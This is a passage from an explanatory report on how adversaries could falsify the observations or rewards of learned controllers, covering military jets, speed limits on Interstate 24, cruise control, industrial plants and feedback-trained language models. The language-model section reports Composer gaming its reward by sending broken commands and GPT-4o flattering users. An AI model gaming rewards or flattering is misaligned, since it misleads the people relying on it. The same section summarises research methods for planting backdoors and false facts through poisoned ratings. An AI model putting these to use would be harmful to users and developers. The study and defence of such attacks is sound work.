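With this kind of training, an enemy on the battlefield has no reward signal to falsify but could still mislead the sensors in flight, and a saboteur could still tamper with the simulator. On the third flight, the team switched off the command-and-control data to test Centaur's robustness, according to ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025). This is a useful test of missing information, but a planned disconnection is easier to handle than a false signal or a loss that an opponent has timed.

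The team also planned to study the flight data and train Centaur further. If that training uses recordings from real flights, false sensor readings could affect later versions, although engineers would have time to examine the recordings first.

Saab planned more flights for 2025, but a limited search found no detailed account of any after 3 June. *KORREKTUR* (2026), a September report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, describes a simulator demonstration in which Centaur beat two experienced human pilots several times. It also reports ongoing tests in real combat aircraft but gives no details. Helsing now trains its system partly in artificial environments, generated by a program after a user chooses the terrain, time of day and visibility. This makes the company less dependent on military recordings but gives it another program to protect from tampering.

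Helsing's next step is an uncrewed jet, the CA-1 Europa, which it hopes to fly in 2027. *Autonomous combat aircraft to be developed by HENSOLDT and Helsing* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Centaur will carry out missions on the aircraft. Huang and colleagues' argument that a bad policy leads to catastrophe holds only if nothing else stops the policy, and in the Gripen the safety pilot could do that. An uncrewed jet needs a substitute for the pilot. Fixed limits on where it may fly depend on trustworthy position data, and a remote abort command depends on a link that an enemy can jam or try to seize.

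### Attacks outside the laboratory

The American military research agency DARPA runs a programme called SABER, in which teams of attackers will test the AI in autonomous military vehicles for weaknesses. According to DARPA's *SABER*, attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". The programme's manager told prospective contractors the same thing in a presentation on 12 March 2025 (Bastian, 2025, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*).

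DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says that most demonstrations have taken place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can access the AI's inner workings. The drone simulations fit this description to varying degrees. Jung and colleagues' more realistic attacker needs no access to the policy, but even that attack has never been tested on a real drone in flight.

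DARPA's statement covers only attacks on AI itself, such as doctored inputs, poisoned data and stolen models. It does not cover jamming a radio link or spoofing a satellite signal, which an enemy can do whether or not the target uses AI. DARPA describes the risks as largely unknown, so it is not suggesting that attacks on AI would fail in the field. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian argues that researchers have concentrated too much on the model and that sensors, data links and the surroundings need testing too.

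SABER could supply some of the evidence that simulations lack. Its test vehicles include a drone with colour and thermal cameras, and ground vehicles with cameras and lidar. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the attackers will have to consider effects on several sensors. They will also receive different amounts of information about the systems, so the exercises should show how much an attack depends on inside knowledge. But the programme covers machine learning in general, so its results may not separate the weaknesses of reinforcement learning from those of other trained networks.

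A limited search found contracts but no published results. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February 2026, and Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May that includes field tests. The plan Bastian described allows four months for preparation and nine for ground vehicles before the drone exercises begin. If that schedule started with the February award, the drone exercises will begin in about March 2027.

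## Learned controllers in service on roads and in industry

On 8 March 2024, a reinforcement learning policy began setting the speed limits on part of Interstate 24, a motorway near Nashville, Tennessee. The system is much better documented than most learned controllers in service, so we can check which of its signals an adversary could usefully falsify or block.

### Speed limits from a simulator

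*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first such deployment. The system covers 17 miles of road with 67 gantries, overhead frames that display the speed limit, spaced about half a mile apart. Every 30 seconds, an agent at each gantry chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The aim is to slow drivers before they reach a queue. The agents made about 34 million decisions in the first six months.

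Researchers trained the policy in a traffic simulator, with eight agents on a seven-mile stretch of road. The reward penalised high speed limits in congested traffic and favoured limits that stepped down smoothly towards a queue, as well as high limits when the road was clear. The researchers assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs. They then installed the same policy at every gantry. The deployed software cleans the sensor data, runs the policy and applies some fixed corrections. None of these steps updates the policy, so there is no live reward for an adversary to falsify.

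The state's account is less clear about whether the speed-limit policy keeps learning in service. The Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025) says that the system "is now learning from real-world scenarios and data inputs". That statement covers a larger software package, which also handles lane closures and is meant to learn from traffic-centre staff's choices. Zhang and colleagues' description is more specific and fits a frozen policy. If the speed-limit policy did learn from the road, false sensor readings could change it, and the damage could outlast the attack.

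The team trained the AI in a simulator partly because of supply problems. According to the department, it had intended to use data from the road, but these problems delayed the roadside equipment until June 2023. Future projects may wait for road data. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2026) recommends that model development ideally wait until field devices produce reliable data. This is sensible advice about quality, but a policy trained on recordings from the road is exposed to anyone who can alter them.

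A frozen policy also changes whenever engineers replace it. By December 2024 the team had issued 16 software releases, some of which refined the speed-limit algorithm. Each release runs for about a month on live data without controlling any signs, then goes through acceptance tests at the department. The month-long trial would probably catch a policy that performed badly in ordinary traffic, but it could miss a backdoor whose trigger did not occur that month. Because all the agents share one policy, the backdoor would be present at all 67 gantries.

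Zhang and colleagues have published the deployed algorithm, with a sample of traffic data and instructions for reproducing its decisions. Many attacks in simulators assume the adversary knows the policy, which is often unrealistic, but anyone can download this one. Publication also lets outsiders look for faults, and knowing the policy does not give an adversary access to the sensors.

### How often the fixed rules intervene

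Four fixed rules limit what the signs can show:

- The limit may fall by at most 10 mph from one gantry to the next as drivers approach a queue.
- The limit must stay close to the measured speed of the traffic in certain conditions. If the policy chooses 30 mph, or chooses 70 mph on a crowded road, the software replaces that choice with a limit based on the measured speed.
- No sign may exceed the legal maximum for its stretch of road.
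- No single sign may show a higher limit than the signs on both sides of it.

Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that the learned policy operates "up to 98% of the time". That figure applies only to gantries where the maximum is 70 mph. The share of decisions that no later rule changed varies a good deal:

| Gantries and hours | Westbound | Eastbound |
|---|---|---|
| All gantries, all day | 81.3% | 87.4% |
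| All gantries, peak hours | 78.4% | 84.4% |
| 70 mph gantries, all day | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| 70 mph gantries, peak hours | 93.0% | 86.5% |

The lower all-day figures are mostly harmless, because six gantries in each direction have a lower legal maximum and the software has to correct the policy whenever the policy chooses 70 mph there on a clear road. The peak-hour figures for the other gantries are more informative, because choosing a limit is difficult then. On the eastbound side, the rules changed more than one decision in eight.

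Even these figures overstate how much the policy decides, because the software removes limits that the first rule forbids before the policy chooses, and Zhang and colleagues count the result as the policy's decision.

### What a false radar reading could do

Each agent observes five numbers: the speed and density of traffic at its own radar sensor, the same two measurements for the next gantry upstream, and the speed limit chosen for the next gantry downstream. The sensors report every 30 seconds and the system averages their readings over 90 seconds, so a single false reading has a limited effect. If a reading is missing, the software estimates it from the remaining data. This handles ordinary breakdowns, but an adversary who blocked the only sensor near a new queue might hide the queue for a while.

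If an adversary made a sensor report traffic moving at 25 mph on a clear road, the policy would probably choose a limit of 30 mph. The rule that compares the limit with the traffic's speed would allow this, because it uses the same false measurement. The rule about gradual steps would then cap the next three signs upstream at 40, 50 and 60 mph. A single false measurement could therefore slow drivers over a mile and a half of clear road.

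The opposite attack is more dangerous. If the sensors report fast, light traffic where there is a queue, the policy would probably leave the signs at 70 mph. None of the four rules would prevent this, because 70 mph is a legal limit that matches the measurements. The traffic centre's software also checks each limit before displaying it, but only for rule violations, so it would not detect that the road is blocked by a queue.

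The same false readings would have misled the hand-written program that previously controlled these signs, because it set limits based on the speeds the sensors measured. With accurate readings, the learned policy is better. Zhang and colleagues ran both programs on the same radar data for 15 weekday mornings, with only the learned one controlling the signs. When drivers were about to meet traffic slower than 30 mph, the learned policy gave the correct warning 88.6% of the time and the hand-written program 74.4%. Their rates of false warnings were almost equal, at 1.6% and 1.7%.

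The researchers could measure this because 276 cameras track individual vehicles on about four miles of the road. When they scored the learned policy using only the radar data it acts on, its warnings appeared to be right 98.0% of the time. The true figure, measured with the cameras, was almost ten points lower. Ordinary averaging in the radar data caused that difference, but in an attack, operators who judged the signs by the falsified sensor data would likewise find nothing wrong, whereas an independent camera would show the queue. The cameras cover only about a quarter of the system.

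Drivers still brake and steer their own cars when a sign is wrong. They can see the traffic ahead, and many of them ignore the speed limit anyway. Gu and Han (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, recommend better enforcement because they worry that commuters will get used to breaking the limit. Ignoring the limit makes the system less useful, but it also reduces the harm from a limit that is wrongly set too low. A missing warning could contribute to a crash, though drivers would face about the same risk as before the signs existed, unless they had come to rely on them.

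It is harder to establish whether the policy still sets the speed limits. CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* reports 70 million decisions in the first year, and the state's report of July 2025 describes the system as in full-time use. The U.S. Department of Transportation has since published *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (July 2026) and lessons on field devices (August 2026), but both rely on the state's report, whose data end in December 2024.

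### Cruise control on the same road

A learned policy that controls a car's acceleration has a more direct effect than a sign. In November 2022, researchers tested learned cruise control on 100 cars on Interstate 24 to try to smooth out the stop-and-go waves that waste fuel in heavy traffic. The I-24 MOTION project, which runs the cameras, dates the experiment to 14–18 November.

*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller designed for this road. The results come from simulation, not from the trial. When one car in 25 used the controller, fuel savings exceeded 15% in traffic with many stop-and-go waves.

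The controller learned in a simulator that replayed recorded road journeys. Its reward depended partly on the fuel used by the car and the 24 cars behind it. A simulator can calculate that figure, but a car on a real motorway cannot measure the fuel used by the cars behind it. An adversary on the road therefore has no reward signal to falsify, and the car could not resume the same training in service without a new source of data.

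The policy observes the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, all measured by the car itself. It also receives average traffic speeds for the road ahead from a commercial data service, about three minutes late. Data from either source can be false, but the consequences differ because fixed rules override the policy when the gap becomes too short or too long. These rules make the car brake as hard as the system allows when the gap is too short and accelerate when it is too long.

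When both cars travel at 30 m/s (67 mph), the emergency rule brakes at any gap below 30 metres, and the other rule accelerates at any gap above 180 metres. Someone who falsified the traffic service's data could make the car widen or narrow the gap, but only between these limits. Blocking the service should do little harm, since Lichtlé and colleagues report that the controller still worked in simulation without information about the road ahead.

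The limits depend on the car's own measurement of the gap. If the real gap is 10 metres and the sensor reports 40, the emergency rule does not act. Lyons and colleagues' safety filter for platoons has the same limitation. In both designs, the distance sensor is the most important thing to protect, whether or not a learned policy issues the acceleration command.

### A distillation column and two cooling systems

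Some industrial controllers also keep learning in service. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control equipment, announced in 2022 that a learned controller had operated the valves of a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days, and in 2023 that the plant's owner had adopted it permanently. The controller learned in a simulator of the plant. According to Yokogawa, the same control model worked in summer and winter and returned to service unchanged after a maintenance shutdown, which suggests that its policy is frozen rather than still learning. Its observations come from the plant's instruments, so faults in those instruments affect it as they would any other controller that uses them. Operators can take back control from it.

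A controller that cools a large building can keep improving as it collects data. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports trials by Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind at two commercial facilities. The agents used about 9% and 13% less energy than the existing controls would have. They learned from the facilities' records and retrained on new data, so their reward depended on measured energy use.

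Here the agent continues to learn from rewards while in service. An adversary who could falsify the energy readings could therefore teach it that wasteful settings were efficient, and it might keep using them after the readings became accurate again. A conventional controller with fixed settings would not learn this error. However, the agent had to respect limits on temperatures and other conditions, and the building's ordinary control system could take over. As long as the temperature sensors were accurate, such an attack would probably result in a higher electricity bill, which would give the owner an independent warning.

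These few cases show that both designs exist outside the laboratory, but they are not a representative sample, and companies have reasons to publicise their successes. Only the agents that retrained in service had an exposed reward, and they controlled things much less dangerous than a vehicle.

### Why attacks would be hard to find in the records

Only a systematic search of incident databases and security advisories could show whether anyone has reported an attack on a reinforcement learning controller in service. DARPA has stated that attacks on AI have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings, which suggests that the search would find few reports. But finding none would prove little, as the records from Interstate 24 illustrate.

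Zhang and colleagues found 546 unexpected traffic jams in the radar data for the first half of 2024, but the traffic centre's database contained only 337 of them. If operators have no record of more than a third of the jams on a closely watched motorway, they could easily miss a sign that showed the wrong limit for five minutes. Anyone who did notice would probably suspect a faulty sensor. The state's report warns that data may be inaccurate because of uncalibrated equipment, user mistakes or unreliable probe data, but does not list deliberate falsification.

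Crash statistics are not much help either. Zhang and colleagues compare the year before the variable signs went live, in June 2023, with the year after:

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| When the signs showed, or would have shown, a reduced limit | 18.4 | 15.8 |
| At other times | 23.6 | 26.5 |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 |

The abstract reports a 26% reduction in the crash rate. This figure seems to be the sum of the 14% fall in the first row and the 12% rise in the second. The total hardly changed, although traffic grew by 6.6%. The learned policy also ran for little more than a quarter of the second year, after hand-written rules had controlled the signs, so the figures are weak evidence about the policy.

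If crashes happen independently, a yearly total of about 500 would typically vary by 22 through chance alone, or almost two a month. An attack that caused one extra crash a month would be hard to distinguish from this variation. Evaluators disagree even about the effect of the whole system. Zhang and colleagues report that secondary crashes, which result from earlier ones, fell by 50%, while Gu and Han put the fall at 13.8%.

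The number of learned controllers in service also affects how much can be concluded from an absence of attacks. If a group of systems has run for a combined n years without an attack, a standard statistical rule puts the highest plausible attack rate at about 3/n a year for each system. Twenty system-years without an attack would therefore be compatible with an attack on each system about every seven years. This estimate holds only if victims notice and publish every attack and adversaries become no more interested in these systems than they have been so far.

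An absence of reports would be more informative about catastrophes, because a pile-up of automated cars or an explosion at a chemical plant would attract investigators, who might well find the cause. If a thorough search found no disasters traced to an attack, that would be good evidence that adversaries are not already causing them through learned controllers with any frequency. We could infer little from it about quieter attacks, or about machines that nobody has deployed yet.

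### What counts as critical

Huang and colleagues' argument concerns critical domains, which governments define in different ways. American law calls infrastructure critical if its loss would debilitate national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The US government recognises 16 critical sectors, including transport, chemicals and information technology. A controller can therefore work in a critical sector even if the worst it can do is waste electricity.

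The European Union's AI Act is more specific about what the AI does. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if the system is intended to be a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A speed-limit controller like the one near Nashville would probably qualify in Europe, since its purpose is partly to prevent crashes. A cooling controller that only saves energy is a less clear case. This category does not mention chemical production, although a mistake in controlling a distillation column can be far more dangerous than one in setting a speed limit.

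These duties largely do not cover the two standard examples of catastrophe. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes. Cars and civil aircraft, including many drones, have their own safety laws, and most of the Act's requirements can apply to them only through those laws.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, has a separate requirement for systems that keep learning while in use. Their developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. A learner's own actions determine what data it gets next, so this risk can arise without an adversary.

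The same article requires protection against deliberate attacks, whether or not the system is still learning. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning and against inputs designed to make a model fail. Such inputs include many false observations. The article does not mention rewards, but a false reward stored for training would fit its description of data poisoning. It covers jamming less fully, though it requires resilience to faults and suggests backup systems.

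These duties do not apply yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of products already covered by certain European safety laws.

In December 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from several other countries published non-binding guidance for industrial operators, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the equipment and software that run physical processes, such as valves, pumps and power stations. Under the guidance, operators should keep people responsible for safety decisions, test AI before it affects a live process, and make sure the process can continue safely if the AI fails. For a controller with a frozen policy, this last measure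 is most useful when the backup has its own sensors.

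## Language models trained on outside feedback

Developers often train language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on ratings from hired workers or the public. An adversary may need only a user account to falsify this kind of reward. By contrast, the speed-limit policy near Nashville appears to no longer be updated, and the cooling agents learned from their buildings' own records.

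### How ratings become a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides into two stages. In the first, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. In the second, reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

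Let r(x, y) be the score of response y to prompt x. The standard assumption is that a rater prefers y to another response z with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r(x, z) − r(x, y)))

A response that scores one point higher than another should therefore win 73% of comparisons between them. Training fits the scores to the recorded choices, whether or not those choices were honest.

Some developers train language models without a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, and the related method KTO uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single responses. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, note that DPO and the two-stage method ideally produce the same result, so false ratings threaten both. A user's behaviour can also serve as the reward. RLinf's *A First Look at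 the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a coding tool in which pressing Tab within ten seconds counts as approval.

In all these systems, the prompt is the observation, the response is the action, and the rating or score is the reward. A user who writes a prompt and rates the response directly controls the observation and the reward, but not the response. An adversary can corrupt the reward with a false rating, or corrupt the observation through prompt injection, which plants misleading content in the text a model reads.

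### Honest ratings and a bad update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the responses. The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes, such as new uses of memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

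The update had passed OpenAI's checks. It scored well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and gave more weight to the users' reactions. The user trial was a poor check on this reward because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to please raters would be expected to do well in it.

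As with the agent in the boat race, the reward taught the wrong behaviour even though nobody had falsified it. The episode shows that honest public ratings can have this effect and that a large company's tests can miss it. It is much weaker evidence about attacks, because many users probably shared a mild preference for agreeable answers, whereas an adversary with a few accounts has to outweigh everyone else. OpenAI also changed several things at once and did not say how much each contributed.

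Cursor, a company that makes programming software, uses its customers' reactions more directly. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how it turns these reactions into rewards and releases a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. Daily Dose of DS dates the description to March 2026 and gives keeping a suggested edit and sending a dissatisfied reply as examples of these reactions.

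Composer's reward went wrong at least twice without an adversary. Cursor's engineers originally discarded any example in which Composer sent an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to avoid a bad reward by sending broken commands when it was likely to fail. A platoon controller that records a blocked cost message as zero has the same flaw, because it also treats missing feedback as favourable. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. The engineers corrected the reward in both cases.

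### Early experiments with false preferences

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest rater who plants a backdoor. The rater writes prompts that ask for harmful help, adds a secret trigger word, and marks the more harmful of two responses as the better one. The table shows how often a reward model with 7 billion parameters still ranked the safer response higher:

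| Share of comparisons falsified | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Falsifying 212 comparisons (0.5% of the data) was enough to make the reward model score the harmful response higher more often than not when the trigger was present. Its accuracy without the trigger did not fall, so an ordinary test would have missed the backdoor. But the language model acquired the backdoor only when the rater falsified about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 comparisons. Rando and Tramèr think falsifying that much is probably impractical, although 3% was enough when they ran the reinforcement learning stage for twice as long.

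The reward model learns by supervised training, so its weakness is not specific to reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning stage made the backdoor harder to plant, but also more general. The trigger worked on new prompts and topics after reinforcement learning, but not when Rando and Tramèr trained the language model only to imitate the poisoned examples.

The second stage resists poisoning partly because a reward can strengthen only responses the model already produces. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added comparisons that favoured praise or criticism of a target such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer, amounting to 1% to 5% of the original data. The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 cases. They estimate that an adversary who could poison only the reward model would need a language model that already mentioned the target in the way the adversary wanted in more than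 5.3% of its responses. Some of the attacks were too obvious to stay hidden, because the model praised the target in at least 95% of its responses.

An adversary who can choose which labels to reverse needs fewer of them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, reversed 0.3% of the labels in a safety dataset and almost always made the reward model favour the responses they wanted to promote. *POISONBENCH* (2024) tested 22 language models and found that larger ones were not always more resistant to poisoning.

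### False facts from ordinary users

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an adversary with no more access than any other user. To get the model to produce a false statement they can reward, the adversary asks it to choose at random between that statement and a true one, then gives a thumbs-up only when it produces the false one.

In the main experiments, 200 of 2,000 rated responses came from the adversary. Hillel and colleagues then asked a 7-billion-parameter model to choose between a true and a false answer. It chose the false answer 65% of the time when the question was about an invented animal, up from 5%, and 81% of the time when it was about financial news, up from 34%. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

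The number of false ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 false ratings among about 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that honest ratings on other subjects do little to cancel false ones. If so, the adversary is much like one who falsifies the reservoir's overflow cost on every visit. They did not test whether 100 false ratings would matter among the millions that a large provider might collect.

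The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even with 2,000 false ratings in a set of 5,000, it did not repeat the planted facts. When half of a set of 10,000 ratings was false, it repeated them in 16% of its answers. DPO also had a weaker effect than KTO, with DPO reaching 11% on two-choice questions and 5% on open ones, although Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable.

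It was easier to make the model write insecure code. After 200 false ratings, 60% of its solutions to open coding tasks did not verify the server's identity, which exposes a program to man-in-the-middle attacks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a model's existing habit than to override its knowledge.

Attackers can still corrupt training when automatic checks replace human raters. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, trained five models on mathematics, science and programming tasks that a program marked as right or wrong. About 200 poisoned tasks, roughly 2% of the training data, created a backdoor without any change to the marking program. When the backdoor's trigger was present, the models gave harmful responses in 60 to 76% of tests, compared with 9 to 25% before training. The adversary tampered with the tasks, which are part of the learner's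 environment.

### Filters, limits on raters and release checks

Filters that look for unusual ratings have performed poorly. In tests on image-generating models, *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) found that the best statistical filter caught 8.6% of false comparisons when set to discard 5% of honest ones. If 100 comparisons in 10,000 were false, the filter would remove about nine of them along with 495 honest ones. Wu and colleagues tried several existing defences, and their attack on the safety dataset still succeeded almost every time. They point out that preferences have no correct answer to check against, so a false rating can pass for an unusual opinion.

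A filter works better when engineers know what to look for. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how each rating affects the reward model's performance on a small set of trusted examples. Its method was more reliable than the others tested at finding ratings that favoured long or flattering responses. It could help prevent another update like OpenAI's, but it would probably miss a false fact about a subject the trusted examples did not cover.

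Trusted data can also protect the reward model. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to choose among a poisoned language model's responses, it seldom picked the ones the adversary wanted unless those were already in the majority. They therefore recommend getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the language model's data.

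A developer could also limit how many ratings each person contributes. Kusaka and colleagues calculate what an untrusted rater could achieve with a given number of labels, and find that simply counting labels understates the danger. Suppose a reward model scores responses by a single feature, and in three comparisons the preferred response has more of that feature, by margins of 1, 1 and 2. Reversing the third label has the same effect on the reward model as reversing the first two. Real reward models use many features, but they often learn from far more comparisons than they have features, so an adversary can usually find a smaller set of labels to reverse for the same effect. The exact results assume that the adversary can adjust the probability of each label continuously, which a real rater cannot do.

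None of these studies tested a limit on ratings per account in practice. If each account could submit ten ratings, an adversary would need ten accounts to supply 100 false ones, so the limit is useful only if accounts are hard to create. Certifying vehicles would similarly stop one car from posing as ten at a traffic light.

Other researchers have looked for guarantees. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) certifies limits on the damage from an adversary who adapts during training, but tests those limits on a much simpler reward model than a chatbot would use. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) adapts DPO to withstand a limited number of reversed labels.

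Checks before release can catch a bad model whatever caused the fault. OpenAI now treats behaviour problems as a reason to block a release and has added tests for flattery. Cursor tests each new version of Composer to see whether it has become worse. A test that scanned generated code for missing identity checks would easily have caught the insecure model in Hillel and colleagues' study, but it would not catch a backdoor whose trigger the testers did not know.

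### Critical uses

Insecure code is the result most relevant to critical systems. If a power company's engineers used a coding assistant that had learned from false ratings, a flaw could enter the company's software without the adversary accessing its network. The attack would still fail if the engineers or their tests found the flaw. Because every user of a new version receives the same model, one successful attack could reach many organisations at once. The provider can withdraw that version for everyone, as OpenAI did, but this would not repair code that customers had already installed.

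The shares of false feedback in these experiments are a poor guide to what an attack on a commercial model would require. The experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, apart from any larger ones in *POISONBENCH*, and none tested a provider's private safeguards. Rando and Tramèr's threshold of 5% and Hillel and colleagues' 100 ratings also come from attacks with different aims.

An organisation that uses a language model for critical work can avoid much of the risk by choosing its own raters and not updating the model once it has been tested. It can often replace raters' opinions with measurements, such as whether a program passes a security test. Medical advice is harder to measure because its results may take weeks to appear. A patient may give a thumbs-up to reassuring advice before learning that it was wrong, so training on ratings collected at the end of the conversation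 would reward reassurance even when it is mistaken.
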